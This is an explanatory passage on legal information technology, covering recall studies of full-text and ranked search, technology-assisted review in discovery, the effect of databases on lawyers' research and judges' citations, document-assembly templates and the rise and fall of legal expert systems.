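Salton was right that the study gives no evidence for human indexing. Howard Turtle, who designed Westlaw's ranked search, told Bauman that years of research had found neither human indexing nor full-text search superior. Each finds documents that the other misses, so he advised using both. Bauman notes that the BART documents had other problems that would have hurt any method, so 20 per cent is not a natural limit of full-text search. The study still shows that experienced lawyers can miss most of the relevant documents while believing they have nearly all of them.

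### Programs trained on marked documents

The STAIRS lawyers could not think of all the search terms they needed, but they recognised a relevant document when they saw one, and almost always judged it the same way when they saw it again. Technology-assisted review, which law firms began to use in discovery in the 2000s, relies on this ability to recognise relevant documents. A lawyer marks example documents as relevant or not, and a program identifies the words that distinguish the relevant ones.

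1. Lawyers read a first batch of documents and mark each as relevant or not.
2. The program gives every word a weight. Words that are common in the relevant documents and rare in the others get a positive weight, and words with the opposite pattern get a negative one.
3. The program scores each unread document by adding up the weights of its words, and ranks the documents by score.
4. The lawyers mark another batch, either the highest-ranked documents or those the program is least sure about, and the program recalculates the weights.
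5. They repeat this until new batches contain hardly anything relevant, then check a random sample of the documents they have not read.

Suppose the lawyers are looking for evidence that a contractor ordered too much steel. After a few batches, "girder" might have a weight of 2, "invoice" 1 and "picnic" −3. A letter containing "girder" and "invoice" scores 3 and moves up the list, while a memo about the invoice for a staff picnic scores −2. The program found "girder" in the marked letters, so nobody had to think of it. A word's weight depends on what the lawyers marked, not on how rare the word is, as it did in ranked search on Westlaw. The method still relies on shared words, so minutes that begin "We all know why we're here" would score highly only if something else in them resembled a marked document.

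Lawyers can estimate recall from the final sample. Suppose they have found 1,600 relevant documents and left 90,000 unread. If a random sample of 1,000 unread documents contains four relevant ones, there are probably about 360 among all the unread documents, and recall is 1,600/1,960, or 82 per cent. Because this estimate rests on only four documents, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 94 per cent. A more precise estimate needs a much larger sample.

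By 2010 courts were ruling on whether such searches were good enough. In *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, Oard, Baron and colleagues (2010) wrote that the size of discovery collections was pushing the usual ways of testing to their limits. The main public tests were at TREC, a yearly series of search experiments run by a US government institute. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) used the 2009 TREC results to compare technology-assisted review with people reading every document.

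The collection held more than 800,000 emails and attachments from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Two teams split five requests. A team from the University of Waterloo in Canada handled four of them by training a program on marked examples. The company H5 handled the fifth, relying largely on rules written by its specialists, so the study did not test only trained programs. For comparison, law students and staff of commercial review firms had read samples of the same documents. A senior lawyer for each request settled disputed cases.

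| Average of five requests | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-assisted review | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Manual review | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The difference in precision was far too large to be due to chance. The difference in recall was not statistically significant, so JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case* describes recall as similar. On average, people on the two teams had to read only about 2 per cent of the collection. The manual reviewers missed between 20 and 75 per cent of the relevant documents, depending on the request, and JD Supra reports that only 4 per cent of the documents they missed were of debatable relevance.

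Before this study, many lawyers had assumed that reading every document was the standard for judging a machine. The results are good evidence against that, but they probably make the two teams look better than they were. Grossman and Cormack chose teams that had performed well, so the figures show what skilled users can achieve, as the words "can be" in the title suggest. The teams also chose which of the reviewers' judgements to challenge in front of the senior lawyer. They had strong reason to challenge judgements that had lowered their scores, and much less reason to look for mistakes in their favour.

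### Searching case law

Critics of the STAIRS study argued that recall would be higher for case law than for a company's letters and memos, because judges write for strangers, explain their reasons and share a stock of legal terms, while engineers writing to colleagues leave out what both sides know. One litigator told Bauman that lawyers "tend to talk with certain buzzwords", which made their documents easy to find.

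Daniel Dabney disagreed in *The Curse of Thamus* (1986), which reviewed the research on full-text search and concluded that the legal databases could do better. Blair treats the article as the most prominent confirmation of his own results. Locke and Zuccon list recall scores from it of about 20 per cent for Westlaw and 11 per cent for LEXIS, but say that it gives little detail about the collections or the queries. In a 1993 study, Dabney used 23 areas of law for which practising lawyers had already listed the relevant cases. Boolean searches found 32 per cent of the listed cases on Westlaw and 26 per cent on LEXIS, with a precision of about 12 per cent on both. On this evidence, the judges' more regular vocabulary did not help as much as the critics had hoped.

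Blair adds that these findings helped persuade Westlaw to supplement its full text with descriptive terms. The findings can hardly explain the headnotes, because Westlaw had included those from its start in 1975.

Low recall may do less harm in case law than in discovery. According to Locke and Zuccon, Dabney held that a lawyer needs every relevant case. Gerson argued in 1999 that the lawyer mainly needs to find one good case quickly, because its headnotes and citations lead to the others. Documents in discovery seldom have anything like a citator, so a letter that the search misses will probably stay missing. Gerson's argument is weaker for new or unusual questions, which may have no well-known case to start from, and a lawyer who overlooks one contrary decision can still lose.

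Turtle compared ranked search with Boolean search in 1994, two years after West launched WIN. He ran 44 questions on two collections of Westlaw documents, once in plain English and once as Boolean queries written by expert searchers. The searchers could take as long as they liked to write the Boolean queries, while the wording of the plain-English questions was fixed. He counted only the first 20 results, because he thought lawyers rarely read further before trying another search.

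| Collection | Search | Precision in the first 20 | Recall in the first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 documents | Boolean | 42.3% | 24.4% |
| 12,000 documents | Plain English, ranked | 57.0% | 32.9% |
| 410,000 documents | Boolean | 61.1% | 21.7% |
| 410,000 documents | Plain English, ranked | 75.9% | 26.9% |

On the larger collection, the first 20 results included about 15 relevant documents with ranked search and 12 with Boolean search. The recall figures look low partly because of the cut-off. If a question has 60 relevant cases, even a perfect search can put only a third of them in the first 20. The cut-off also favours a method that lists the best results first, whereas Boolean systems commonly listed the newest first. Turtle worked for the company that sold WIN, but Locke and Zuccon call his test the most thorough one of Boolean search for case law, and its results match what researchers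 had found with other kinds of text.

Ranking gives a system's designers more influence over what a lawyer reads, and different designers make different choices. In *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), Susan Nevelow Mart, a law librarian at the University of Colorado, compared the first ten results of the same 50 searches on Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. On average, 40 per cent of the cases appeared in only one of the six databases, and only about 7 per cent appeared in all six. About 67 per cent of the results on Westlaw and 57 per cent on Lexis Advance were relevant, compared with roughly 40 per cent on the four newer services.

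These figures measure precision, and nobody knows how many relevant cases all six databases missed. But the small overlap implies that a lawyer who reads ten results from one database will often miss relevant cases that another would have shown. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because a well-settled point may have hundreds of relevant cases and any ten of them might be enough.

### Scores for current tools

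None of these numbers describes the databases that lawyers use now, and newer recall figures are scarce. Locke and Zuccon attribute the lack of published research to commercial providers who do not want to help their competitors. The public test collections they found were small or had few questions. Providers can also learn from their customers' searches, so they have less need of such collections. In *Information Retrieval Evaluation in the Real-World*, a talk from late 2025 about the legal technology industry, Roegiest says the aim of testing is to find out whether a system has probably met the user's need. That usually still means checking whether the documents it returns are relevant.

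Recent tests have mostly looked at the generative AI that legal databases now offer, which finds cases and then writes an answer from them. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, in a study published in a journal in 2025. They found, as quoted in CCBJ's *interesting x2*, that the tools made fewer errors than GPT-4 alone but gave incorrect information in more than 17 per cent of queries. Thomson Reuters objected that researchers should test each product on the task it was designed for. The tests date from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so the error rate is probably out of date. It also cannot be compared with the 20 per cent for STAIRS, because an answer can be correct and still leave out most of the relevant cases.

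## How databases changed the way lawyers research

In the STAIRS test, paralegals searched at the terminal and lawyers judged the results. The founders of OBAR, the Ohio project that became LEXIS, came to want lawyers to search on their own instead. Databases changed who does legal research, though less than the founders hoped. They also changed how people search and may have changed what judges cite.

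### Lawyers at the terminal

The Ohio lawyers first saw the problem with legal research as time lost fetching books, and expected a computer to speed up the courts and make legal services cheaper, according to *The Computer in the Law Firm*. They also hoped to help small firms, which lacked the libraries and research staff of large ones, according to MIT SHASS's *Investigating the intersection of law and technology*, a profile of the historian Alex Reiss Sorokin. Once they were working with computer specialists, they began to describe the problem as dependence on other people, whose judgement might be subjective.

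Reiss Sorokin (2024) argues in her doctoral thesis that OBAR's promoters stressed direct use by lawyers to cast suspicion on human judgement and make the computer look objective. Rubin's praise of LEXIS in 1974 for removing "third-party judgment" fits this account. But the engineers had also wanted direct use, and not only for lawyers. Richard Giering, who developed the underlying software at Data Corporation, said in *Online Before the Internet, Part 6* (Bjørner and Ardito, 2004) that he had designed it for whoever needed the information, whether a lawyer or a doctor, and not for a librarian. "We did not want anyone interposed", he said. He was looking back more than thirty years, but if he remembered correctly, distrust of legal editors cannot fully explain the emphasis on direct use.

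EDP Analyzer's *The New Interactive Search Systems* (1975) reported that users of search services could in theory search for themselves, but that a trained specialist usually operated the terminal.

Many lawyers did not want to operate a terminal either. Bjørner recalls that Rubin thought lawyers could neither type nor spell, and wanted a terminal that would practically type for them. Giering wanted a general design that would suit all kinds of customers, and the two fell out over this in 1971, but Rubin got his way. According to LLRX's *Lawyers, Libraries, and Technology* (1998), typing still carried a stigma for lawyers, presumably because it was secretaries' work, until Windows let them point and click instead. Reiss Sorokin found in letters and call reports from the 1970s that early users in Ohio also disputed whether the system was accurate. Some offices could not have used it at all,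 because their telephone exchanges could not carry the signal. Giering discovered this by driving around Ohio with a terminal in the boot of his car and calling the computer from pay phones.

Other people therefore continued to do much of the searching. In *OBAR*, Asman (1973) discusses law students who used the system for research. At the Justice Department in 1974, lawyers without a terminal could send in their questions by telephone or post. The Texas Lawbook reports that librarians in law firms became the expert searchers and taught lawyers to use the databases, while the assistants who had looked after the printed volumes became less necessary. Some libraries also had librarians run searches for visitors. LexisNexis explained in Information Today in 2003 that libraries were reluctant to let visitors log on themselves because a visitor could then run up charges on the library's account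 from another computer.

West's editors also kept writing headnotes, and Mead's staff decided which courts to load and which words to leave out of the index. A lawyer at a terminal still depended on all these people but no longer dealt with them. Reiss Sorokin concludes in the MIT profile that computers moved the work around without eliminating it. Lawyers in Alberta, for example, told surveyors that research took about 10 per cent of their time in 1972 and 12 per cent in 1990, according to *Information Sources in Legal Research*.

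### Small firms and free databases

Although OBAR's founders had wanted to help small firms, Mead sold LEXIS to large ones first. Bourne's draft history of online services said that LEXIS had missed an opportunity by neglecting small firms. Bob Bennett, who had been in charge of marketing at Mead, objected that LEXIS would have died if it had depended on them (Bourne, 1997, *Notes of 7/14/97 Call from Bob Bennett*). Even with large firms as customers, Mead had no annual operating profit until 1977. Reiss Sorokin concludes that LEXIS could become a national product only by cutting its ties to the bar association and giving up its social aims.

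John Randall saw this as a danger to the profession. He urged bar associations to train lawyers in computer research and to discourage converting law libraries into data banks, so that independent family lawyers would have the same advantages as government lawyers and members of large firms. The Ohio State Bar Association eventually returned to its original aim by financing Casemaker, a cheap web service for small firms, which state bar associations then offered to lawyers. The idea came from a litigator named Shea who, according to the Oregon State Bar, was tired of facing opponents whose briefcases were full of research from the big publishers.

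Free databases also reached people who were not lawyers. After Cornell's institute and AustLII, similar institutes opened in Canada, in Britain and Ireland, and in southern Africa, and many courts and governments put their own texts online. Bing thought a single national system had never been likely, because the technology changed so fast and legal systems are so complex. He favoured many services that cooperate.

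American lawyers normally cite the page numbers of West's reporters, however, so a free copy of a decision without them was of limited use in court. In the 1980s Mead wanted to mark in the LEXIS text where each West page began, a practice known as star pagination, so that lawyers could cite a page without opening the book. West sued, and a federal appeals court sided with it, partly because star pagination would remove the need for books into which West had put so much work, as Above the Law recounts. The companies settled, and Mead paid for a licence. About ten years later smaller publishers challenged West's claim to the page numbers, and in 1998 a different appeals court ruled in their favour.

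None of this made small firms equal to large ones. Reiss Sorokin points out that although the law itself is free, turning thousands of decisions into something lawyers can use takes a lot of money and labour.

### Searching by facts or by legal category

According to *Technological Developments in Legal Research*, a lawyer using West's digests first had to choose a legal category from over 400 topics, divided into about 100,000 key numbers. In *Collapse of the Structure of the Legal Research Universe*, Berring wrote in 1994 that research and legal reasoning are closely intertwined in American law schools. He observed that with full-text search, researchers no longer needed West to organise the law for them, because they could make up a new search every time.

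Barbara Bintliff thought this was a loss. When she used the digests, she scanned the key numbers around the one she wanted and came across cases that widened or narrowed the rule. A computer search showed only what matched her words, and she warned that searching this way could make a lawyer's reasoning "lumpy". Carol Bast and Ransford Pyle worried that lawyers would search for cases with the same facts, find some, and stop before working out a legal theory. In *Accessing Law*, Krieger and Kuh (2014) collected these and other predictions and noted that few people had tested them.

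Lee Peoples had run one of the more ambitious tests, in which 28 advanced law students answered questions with the printed digest, a Boolean search and KeySearch, a Westlaw tool based on key-number topics. Half the questions asked for a case that stated a rule, such as whether a state may ban offensive symbols on number plates. The other half asked for a case with particular facts, such as the theft of rare coins from a hotel safe. Students did slightly better on the rules with the computer and on the facts with the digest, the opposite of what the critics would have expected. However, each question had one correct case, so Peoples measured whether students could find an answer, while the critics were more worried about whether they would understand it.

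Krieger and Kuh studied the process of research instead. They gave 20 students at Hofstra University in New York the same problem, in which a tenant who has just renewed her lease learns that her new neighbour is a convicted rapist. No single case settled what she could do. Ten students used only books and ten used only Westlaw or LexisNexis, for up to 80 minutes. The students thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded what they said and every page or screen they looked at. The researchers classified each search by whether it started from a legal concept, from the facts or from a particular source, such as a housing code.

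| Total for ten students | Books | Databases |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 52 | 158 |
| – by legal concept | 32 (62%) | 34 (22%) |
| – by facts | 5 (10%) | 101 (64%) |
| – by particular source | 15 (29%) | 23 (15%) |
| Cases opened | 3 | 98 |
| Statutes and regulations opened | 15 | 29 |
| Secondary sources opened | 131 | 36 |
| Times a student browsed an index or table of contents | 26 | 6 |

Secondary sources are works that explain the law or help people find it, as opposed to the law itself.

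One student in the database group illustrates the critics' point. She half remembered the warranty of habitability, a landlord's duty to keep a home fit to live in, but typed "habituality". She then went back to searching for the facts, with queries such as "evict! w/s rapist", which looks for both words in one sentence. She ran ten searches in about seven minutes. The index of a book on landlord and tenant law would probably have given her the right word.

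The critics were right that people with a database search more by facts. But the database group also ran as many searches by legal concept as the book group, so in the group as a whole the fact searches did not replace conceptual ones, though three of its ten students never searched by concept. The book group's research was also weak, as its members opened only three cases between them. Some of the difference in cases opened was unavoidable, since nobody can find a case by opening reporters at random. Krieger and Kuh add that more experienced users of books, or students with more time, might have reached more cases.

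Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers did not assign students to the groups at random. Only students with some experience of print research could join the book group, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Nearly half of the book group still said during the session that they wanted to use a computer, and nobody in the database group asked for a book. The researchers also did not grade the answers, because the problem had no agreed solution.

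All ten students in the book group mentioned landlord and tenant law in their conclusions, compared with seven in the database group. Five in the database group mentioned the law of negligence and other civil wrongs, compared with three in the book group. Krieger and Kuh suspect that some students in the database group came across the many cases about tenants injured by intruders and got lost in them.

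Kuh (2008) predicted in *Electronically Manufactured Law* that researchers using databases would differ more in the legal theories they chose and would make more far-fetched arguments. The 2014 study did not test this directly, and its results are mixed. The database group's conceptual searches covered five areas of law, while the book group's covered only two. In their conclusions, however, the book group mentioned all five areas and the database group mentioned four.

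### What judges cite

Databases made it easy to find more cases, but they may have led judges to cite fewer different cases in string citations, which are lists of cases that all support the same point. Casey Fronk studied citations by federal appeals courts and concluded in 2010 that electronic research had caused a statistically significant drop in that number. In 2011 Sara Lowe and Karen Wallace examined citations in law reviews after HeinOnline, a database of legal journals, had put the full text of older articles online. They found that the older articles were not cited any more often than before.

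Studies like these can show whether citations changed as databases spread, but they are much weaker evidence of why, because other things changed in the same years. For example, American appeals courts mark many of their decisions as unpublished, and some used to forbid lawyers from citing them. Databases made these decisions easy to find, and a federal rule then required the appeals courts to allow citation of those issued from 2007 onwards. If citations to unpublished decisions rose after that, a simple count could not separate the effect of the databases from that of the rule.

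*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Ireland that tested whether Wikipedia affects which precedents judges cite. American judges had cited Wikipedia openly since 2004, mostly on questions of fact, and by October 2022 a Westlaw search found it in 545 state and 1,834 federal cases. But a judge who learns of a precedent from Wikipedia will normally cite only the precedent, so counting citations of Wikipedia would miss this influence.

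Ireland suited the experiment because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases. Law teachers and students wrote articles about 154 decisions of the Irish Supreme Court. The researchers matched decisions from the same year and area of law that had similar records of citations and press coverage. They chose 77 at random, posted the articles about them in 2019 and 2020, and withheld the other 77. They compared how citations to the two groups changed. Important cases tend to attract both Wikipedia articles and citations, so choosing at random kept importance from distorting the comparison.

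Having an article raised citations to a case by more than 20 per cent, ScienceBlog reports. The true effect on judges' habits may be somewhat smaller. If a judge cited a case with an article instead of a similar case without one, the first group gained a citation and the second lost one, which would exaggerate the difference.

The trial measured the effect of access to information, not of search software. The Irish courts already published these judgments for free, and everyone had the same search tools for both groups of cases. The articles added a short summary that an ordinary web search would show near the top of its results. The trial therefore did not test whether databases changed citations compared with books, or whether ranked search changed them compared with Boolean search. Both effects are more plausible, though, given its finding that judges cite a precedent more when it is easier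 to find and understand.

The increase came almost entirely from the High Court, which hears cases for the first time and has the heaviest caseload. The researchers found no significant effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. MIT CSAIL's *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior* says this is because busy judges and clerks find Wikipedia more convenient. That is plausible, but the courts differ in other ways too, and the researchers did not vary workloads. Lawyers may also have found the cases on Wikipedia and cited them in written arguments that the judges then read. Whoever used the articles seems to have read them fairly closely, because the articles' wording also appeared in the judgments.

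## How online forms and document assembly work

Online legal forms produce a new text, unlike search systems, which help people find existing ones. The forms use a method called document assembly, in which a lawyer writes the wording in advance and the program selects and completes it using the user's answers.

### Inside a template

Most of the lawyer's work goes into the template, a model document that also contains instructions to the program. A blank marks a place for an answer, such as a name or a date. Each blank has a label, so the user types a name once and the program copies it wherever it belongs. If a clause has a condition, the program includes it only when the answers meet that condition. The program prints a repeated section once for every item in a list, such as each child in a will. It collects the answers in an interview, a series of questions on the screen.

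Suppose a legal aid office writes a template for tenants whose landlords have sued to evict them for unpaid rent. A tenant who wants to fight the case must file an answer, which tells the court why the landlord should lose. The interview in this invented example has four questions:

1. What is your name?
2. Which payments have you made towards the rent that the landlord says you owe? (Give the amount and date of each, or leave this blank.)
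3. Does your home need serious repairs that you have told the landlord about?
4. On what date did you tell the landlord?

The template has two conditional clauses, and the first of them contains a repeated line.

| Text in the template | When the program includes it |
|---|---|
| I, [name], dispute the landlord's claim. | Always |
| I have already paid rent that the landlord says I owe. | If the user listed a payment in question 2 |
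| I paid [amount] on [date]. | Once for each payment |
| My home needs serious repairs. I told the landlord about them on [date told]. | If the answer to question 3 is yes |
| I ask the court to dismiss the claim. | Always |

Two tenants, Ana Ruiz and Ben Cole, go through the same interview and get different documents.

| | Ana Ruiz | Ben Cole |
|---|---|---|
| Question 2 | $600 on 2 March; $300 on 9 March | Blank |
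| Question 3 | No | Yes |
| Question 4 | Does not appear | 14 January |
| Finished document | I, Ana Ruiz, dispute the landlord's claim. I have already paid rent that the landlord says I owe. I paid $600 on 2 March. I paid $300 on 9 March. I ask the court to dismiss the claim. | I, Ben Cole, dispute the landlord's claim. My home needs serious repairs. I told the landlord about them on 14 January. I ask the court to dismiss the claim. |

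Ana never sees question 4 because her document does not need the date. The lawyer can arrange this by writing a branch into the interview that skips to the end after a "no" to question 3. Some programs instead work through the template from the top and ask a question only when they reach a blank or a condition that depends on an answer they do not yet have. The date is inside the repairs clause, which such a program skips for Ana, so it never asks her for it.

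Two independent conditions allow four different documents, and ten allow 1,024. Nobody will proofread all of those, so a mistake can go unnoticed until a user gives a rare combination of answers. Even in this small template, a tenant who has paid nothing and needs no repairs gets a document that disputes the claim without giving any reason. A careful author would have the program stop at that point and suggest talking to a lawyer.

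The program also has no information about whether disrepair is a defence to eviction. The lawyer settled that when writing the condition, and someone has to rewrite the condition if the law changes. Ben had to decide himself whether his repairs were "serious".

### From Sprowl's program to LegalZoom

James Sprowl's drafting program at the American Bar Foundation already worked from the template in this way. The project began as a modest study of whether a computer could put together wills, trusts and complaints (the papers that start a lawsuit). By the time of Sprowl's *Automating the Legal Reasoning Process* (1979), it had grown into a major research effort, and the foundation was testing a prototype in the field. The project's main result was a restricted version of English that both lawyers and the computer could read. A lawyer or an assistant rewrote a form in this language and entered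 it into the computer. The form then controlled the interview, so nobody had to write a separate program.

Timmer and Rietveld (2019), in *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice*, credit Sprowl with the first article on rule-based systems in legal practice. This is true only if one excludes research programs, because the *Harvard Law Review* had already published an article in 1977 on TAXMAN, a research program that applied rules of corporate tax law.

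Sprowl's language was easier to read than ordinary code, but it was still a programming language, and its instructions were mixed in with the legal text. Daskalopulu and Sergot criticise it on both grounds in *A Constraint-Driven System for Contract Assembly*. They were working on contracts for the supply of natural gas, which typically ran to 200 or 300 pages. Their own system stored a contract's structure separately from its wording. One standard engineering contract they used as a model had 20 parts, ten of them optional. The system was also designed to keep every version of a section that earlier users had chosen, with their reasons. In one real contract, someone had replaced "shall" with "may" without explanation, so that an engineer no longer had a duty to warn the contractor about slow progress, only the power to do so.

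Commercial products mostly kept the instructions in the text, which let lawyers work in their usual word processor. HotDocs, on sale since the 1990s, is one of the best known. *Knowledge-Based Legal Document Assembly* (Marković and Gostojić, 2020) describes a HotDocs template as a combination of text, blanks and logic, and says the template's author can build an interview to go with it. Its competitors ContractExpress and XpressDox generate the interview from the template automatically.

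These products were made for law firms and legal departments. A2J Author ("A2J" stands for "access to justice") is for people who go to court without a lawyer. Chicago-Kent College of Law developed it with a non-profit maker of law school software. Court and legal aid staff can write an interview in it without knowing how to program. The user answers simple questions while a cartoon guide leads the way to a courthouse, and the answers can then go into a HotDocs template.

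Many of these interviews run on LawHelp Interactive, a free service of the American non-profit Pro Bono Net. Nearly a million people used it in 2022, according to *Practical Artificiality* (Lauritsen, 2023). The figure is second-hand, because Marc Lauritsen has built such systems since the 1980s but does not work for the service. It counts people who used an interview or received documents, some of whom may never have filed anything with a court.

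LegalZoom sells the public legal documents, including wills and the papers for forming a company. It also files the company papers with the state. Customers can pay extra to consult a lawyer. Lawsuits have accused LegalZoom of practising law without a licence.

By 2021 this was a crowded market. Stanford CodeX's *CodeX Machine Generated Legal Documents Project* (2021) counted around 250 companies in legal document automation and described the practice as close to mainstream. Lauritsen's article cites another count of over 250 vendors two years later. Neither count measures how much lawyers used the products.

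### Fixed forms, branches and chained rules

The simplest online form is a fixed one, such as a PDF from a court's website. Everyone gets the same text, often with common defences listed beside boxes to tick. Ben would have to read the box about rent payments and work out that it does not apply to him. A PDF that copies his name onto every page saves typing, but he still has to decide which boxes apply.

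In a template with branches, such as the one above, the author has already worked out what should follow from each answer. The program only has to check which conditions the answers meet.

An expert system holds rules of law as separate statements. The program, rather than its author, works out the route from the questions to the answer by linking rules, so that the conclusion of one meets a condition of another.

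The best-known legal example came from Imperial College London. The British Nationality Act 1981 had created several new classes of citizenship, and a group of computer scientists wanted to see whether a program could apply it. In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into rules for the programming language Prolog, without help from a legal expert. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result. Simplified, three of the rules are:

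1. A person is a British citizen on a certain date if he or she is alive, became a citizen on or before that date, and has not lost citizenship since.
2. A person becomes a citizen at birth if born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983 to a qualifying parent.
3. A parent qualifies if, on the day of the birth, he or she was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether Peter, born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program starts from the conclusion and looks for facts to support it, a method called backward chaining. Under rule 1 it must show that Peter became a citizen, so it goes to rule 2. Rule 2 requires a qualifying parent, so it goes to rule 3 and prompts the user for the name of Peter's father, and the user types "William".

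The program must now determine whether William was a British citizen in May 1983, which takes it back to rule 1. William was born in 1952, so rule 2 does not cover him. The program tries other rules and reaches one that automatically made people British citizens if, just before the Act took effect, they were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right to live in Britain. The user confirms that William was one of them, so Peter has a qualifying parent. After two more questions, about whether Peter has ever given up his citizenship or had it taken away, the program answers yes.

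The user can type "why" when a question appears to see which rule uses the answer, and "how" at the end to see the steps behind the conclusion.

The same law could be drawn as a decision tree, a chart in which each answer leads to the next question. Sergot and colleagues sketched the start of one and pointed out that each path through it amounts to a rule. But their tree simply asks whether the parent is British, so a user who did not know whether William was British would need another tree to work it out, whereas the program reuses the rules it already has. The rules can also answer questions that nobody planned for. Sergot and colleagues used them to derive a few general consequences of the Act, and suggested that officials could test a draft law this way before it came into force.

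Getting the rules right took much trial and error. The first version of rule 2 recorded only that someone was a citizen. A later subsection of the Act depends on which provision made the person a citizen, so the group had to add the provision and the date. Another section allows children to become legitimate when their parents marry, which can change who legally counts as a child's father. The group therefore had to attach a date to every statement that one person was another's parent.

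The Act requires some applicants to be of "good character", a vague term that it does not define. The program assumes that such a condition is met and includes it in the answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL, a research project on computer-readable law, notes that this avoids having to represent the vague idea in the program at all. The user still has to decide whether Peter is of good character, which is the question a lawyer might have been most useful for.

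Missing facts could lead the program to a wrong answer, because Prolog normally treats whatever it cannot prove as false. This suits most exceptions, because if nothing shows that an exception applies to William, it is reasonable to assume that it does not. But the Act presumes that a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom has a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. If the parents are unknown, Prolog would treat its failure to find a qualifying parent as proof that there is none and refuse citizenship, the opposite of the intended result. The group avoided this by having the program check the parents' status only once the user has identified both of them.

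The Act came to about 500 rules. The working version had about 150, because no more would fit on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The group tested it on a limited number of real and imaginary people and never meant to turn it into a finished product.

### Programs that combine rules and templates

Sprowl combined two of these designs from the start by letting lawyers write statutes and regulations, as well as forms, in his language. A tax rule could then help determine which clauses went into a trust. Another early system, Scrivener, was an expert system shell (an expert system with no rules in it yet) adapted to produce text.

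Marković and Gostojić built a prototype in Serbia that keeps the two stages apart. It interviews the user, reasons over a set of rules and then fills in a template. Their example is how to choose the court for a criminal case:

- If the maximum sentence is ten years or less, the case goes to a basic court.
- If the maximum sentence is more than ten years, it goes to a higher court.
- If the defendant is a minor, it goes to a higher court.

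Suppose a 16-year-old is charged with an offence that carries at most five years. The first rule points to the basic court and the last to the higher court. To resolve the conflict, the prototype stores a ranking that gives the rule on minors priority because it is more specific. The program concludes that the higher court has jurisdiction and puts this into the template as if the user had typed it. It also produces a diagram of the rules it used, so the user can see the reasons.

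Marković and Gostojić object that HotDocs, A2J Author and similar products cannot express a rule that gives way to a stronger one. However, a HotDocs author could get the same document by writing one condition that selects the higher court if the defendant is a minor or the maximum sentence is over ten years. Keeping the rules separate helps later, when parliament amends one of them or a user wants to know the reason for the result. This is hardly worth the extra work for three rules, but it may well be for several hundred.

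JusticeBot, developed at the University of Montreal, combines rules with past cases to help people without legal training explore their rights, mainly in disputes between landlords and tenants. When a rule depends on a vague term, JusticeBot shows the user how judges have applied it in earlier cases. Ben, for example, could have compared his repairs with ones that a judge had found serious. Westermann and Savelka (2024) write in *Analyzing Images of Legal Documents* that thousands of people have benefited from JusticeBot, which Hannes Westermann helped develop. Use alone does not show whether the information helped people settle their disputes.

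A user may not be able to tell these designs apart, because they can all appear as a list of questions followed by a document or an answer.

### Why legal expert systems declined

In the 1980s many researchers expected expert systems to make good legal advice cheap. British work benefited from the Alvey Programme, a government scheme that spent £200 million of public money on advanced computing across many fields. According to Philip Leith's *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), most researchers had dropped the term "legal expert system" by about 2000 in favour of the more modest "decision support system". Leith, a law professor in Belfast, had taken part in the dispute he described, having attacked the Imperial College group's approach in a 1986 paper.

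Leith's main objection is that knowing the rules is only a small part of a lawyer's expertise. The barristers he and John Morison interviewed valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the law itself. They also worried about whether the client was lying and which judge would hear the case. When the law did matter, it was usually because the two sides disagreed about what it meant. Leith asks the reader to imagine two litigants in court, each with an expert system's printout in his favour.

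Leith also argues that the designers paid too little attention to what users wanted. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program for choosing antibiotics, did well in the laboratory, but doctors did not use it on the wards. A sentencing program for magistrates never got beyond demonstrations. Leith doubts that magistrates wanted a computer to structure their decisions, or that points of law were the hard part of their work. He concludes that legal expert systems were "not much different from a list of boxes to tick" and mostly went unused.

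Leith's first argument is strong for contested court cases but weaker for an official who handles thousands of similar applications, where the two sides seldom argue about what the rule means. Sergot and colleagues had made this distinction themselves in 1986, writing that they were applying rules mechanically to individual cases and had not tried to simulate legal reasoning as a whole.

The group also proposed a way to handle disputed rules. In *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving*, Kowalski and Sergot (1990) suggested keeping programs with a single fixed interpretation for routine administration. For advising citizens and testing proposed laws, they suggested more complex programs that would hold several conflicting interpretations. Leith's two litigants could then in principle get the same printout, with the arguments for both sides, but they still could not learn from it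 which side the judge would prefer.

Robert Kowalski, the leading figure in logic programming at Imperial College, conceded in 2001 that logic programming had failed to live up to some of its most ambitious promises, and in particular had not replaced conventional programming languages. He was judging it as a basis for all of computing, and the nationality program needed much less from it.

Greenleaf, Mowbray and Chung (2019) offer a more modest defence in *Legal Information Institutes and AI*, based on their long experience with DataLex, a rule-based system at the free legal database AustLII. They agree that nobody can put all the knowledge needed to solve users' problems into a program, so they think the knowledge in the program should be combined with the user's own. DataLex chains rules together, and the user judges the points the rules leave open, using links to the statutes and cases.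 A program can be useful even if it soon reaches its limit and refers the user to a lawyer. They expect the best results where a problem depends on complicated legislation or a series of procedural steps.

Others still saw a need for automation. Morris (2020), in *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, argues that demand for legal services exceeds supply, that automation could increase the supply, and that logic programming suits the legal reasoning involved. Susskind (2010), in *Legal Informatics*, thought lawyers had adapted too little to the opportunities computers offered. His paper appeared in the same journal issue as Leith's. Susskind had helped write the Latent Damage System of 1988, which covered six pages of dense legislation and was one of the few legal expert systems to reach the public.

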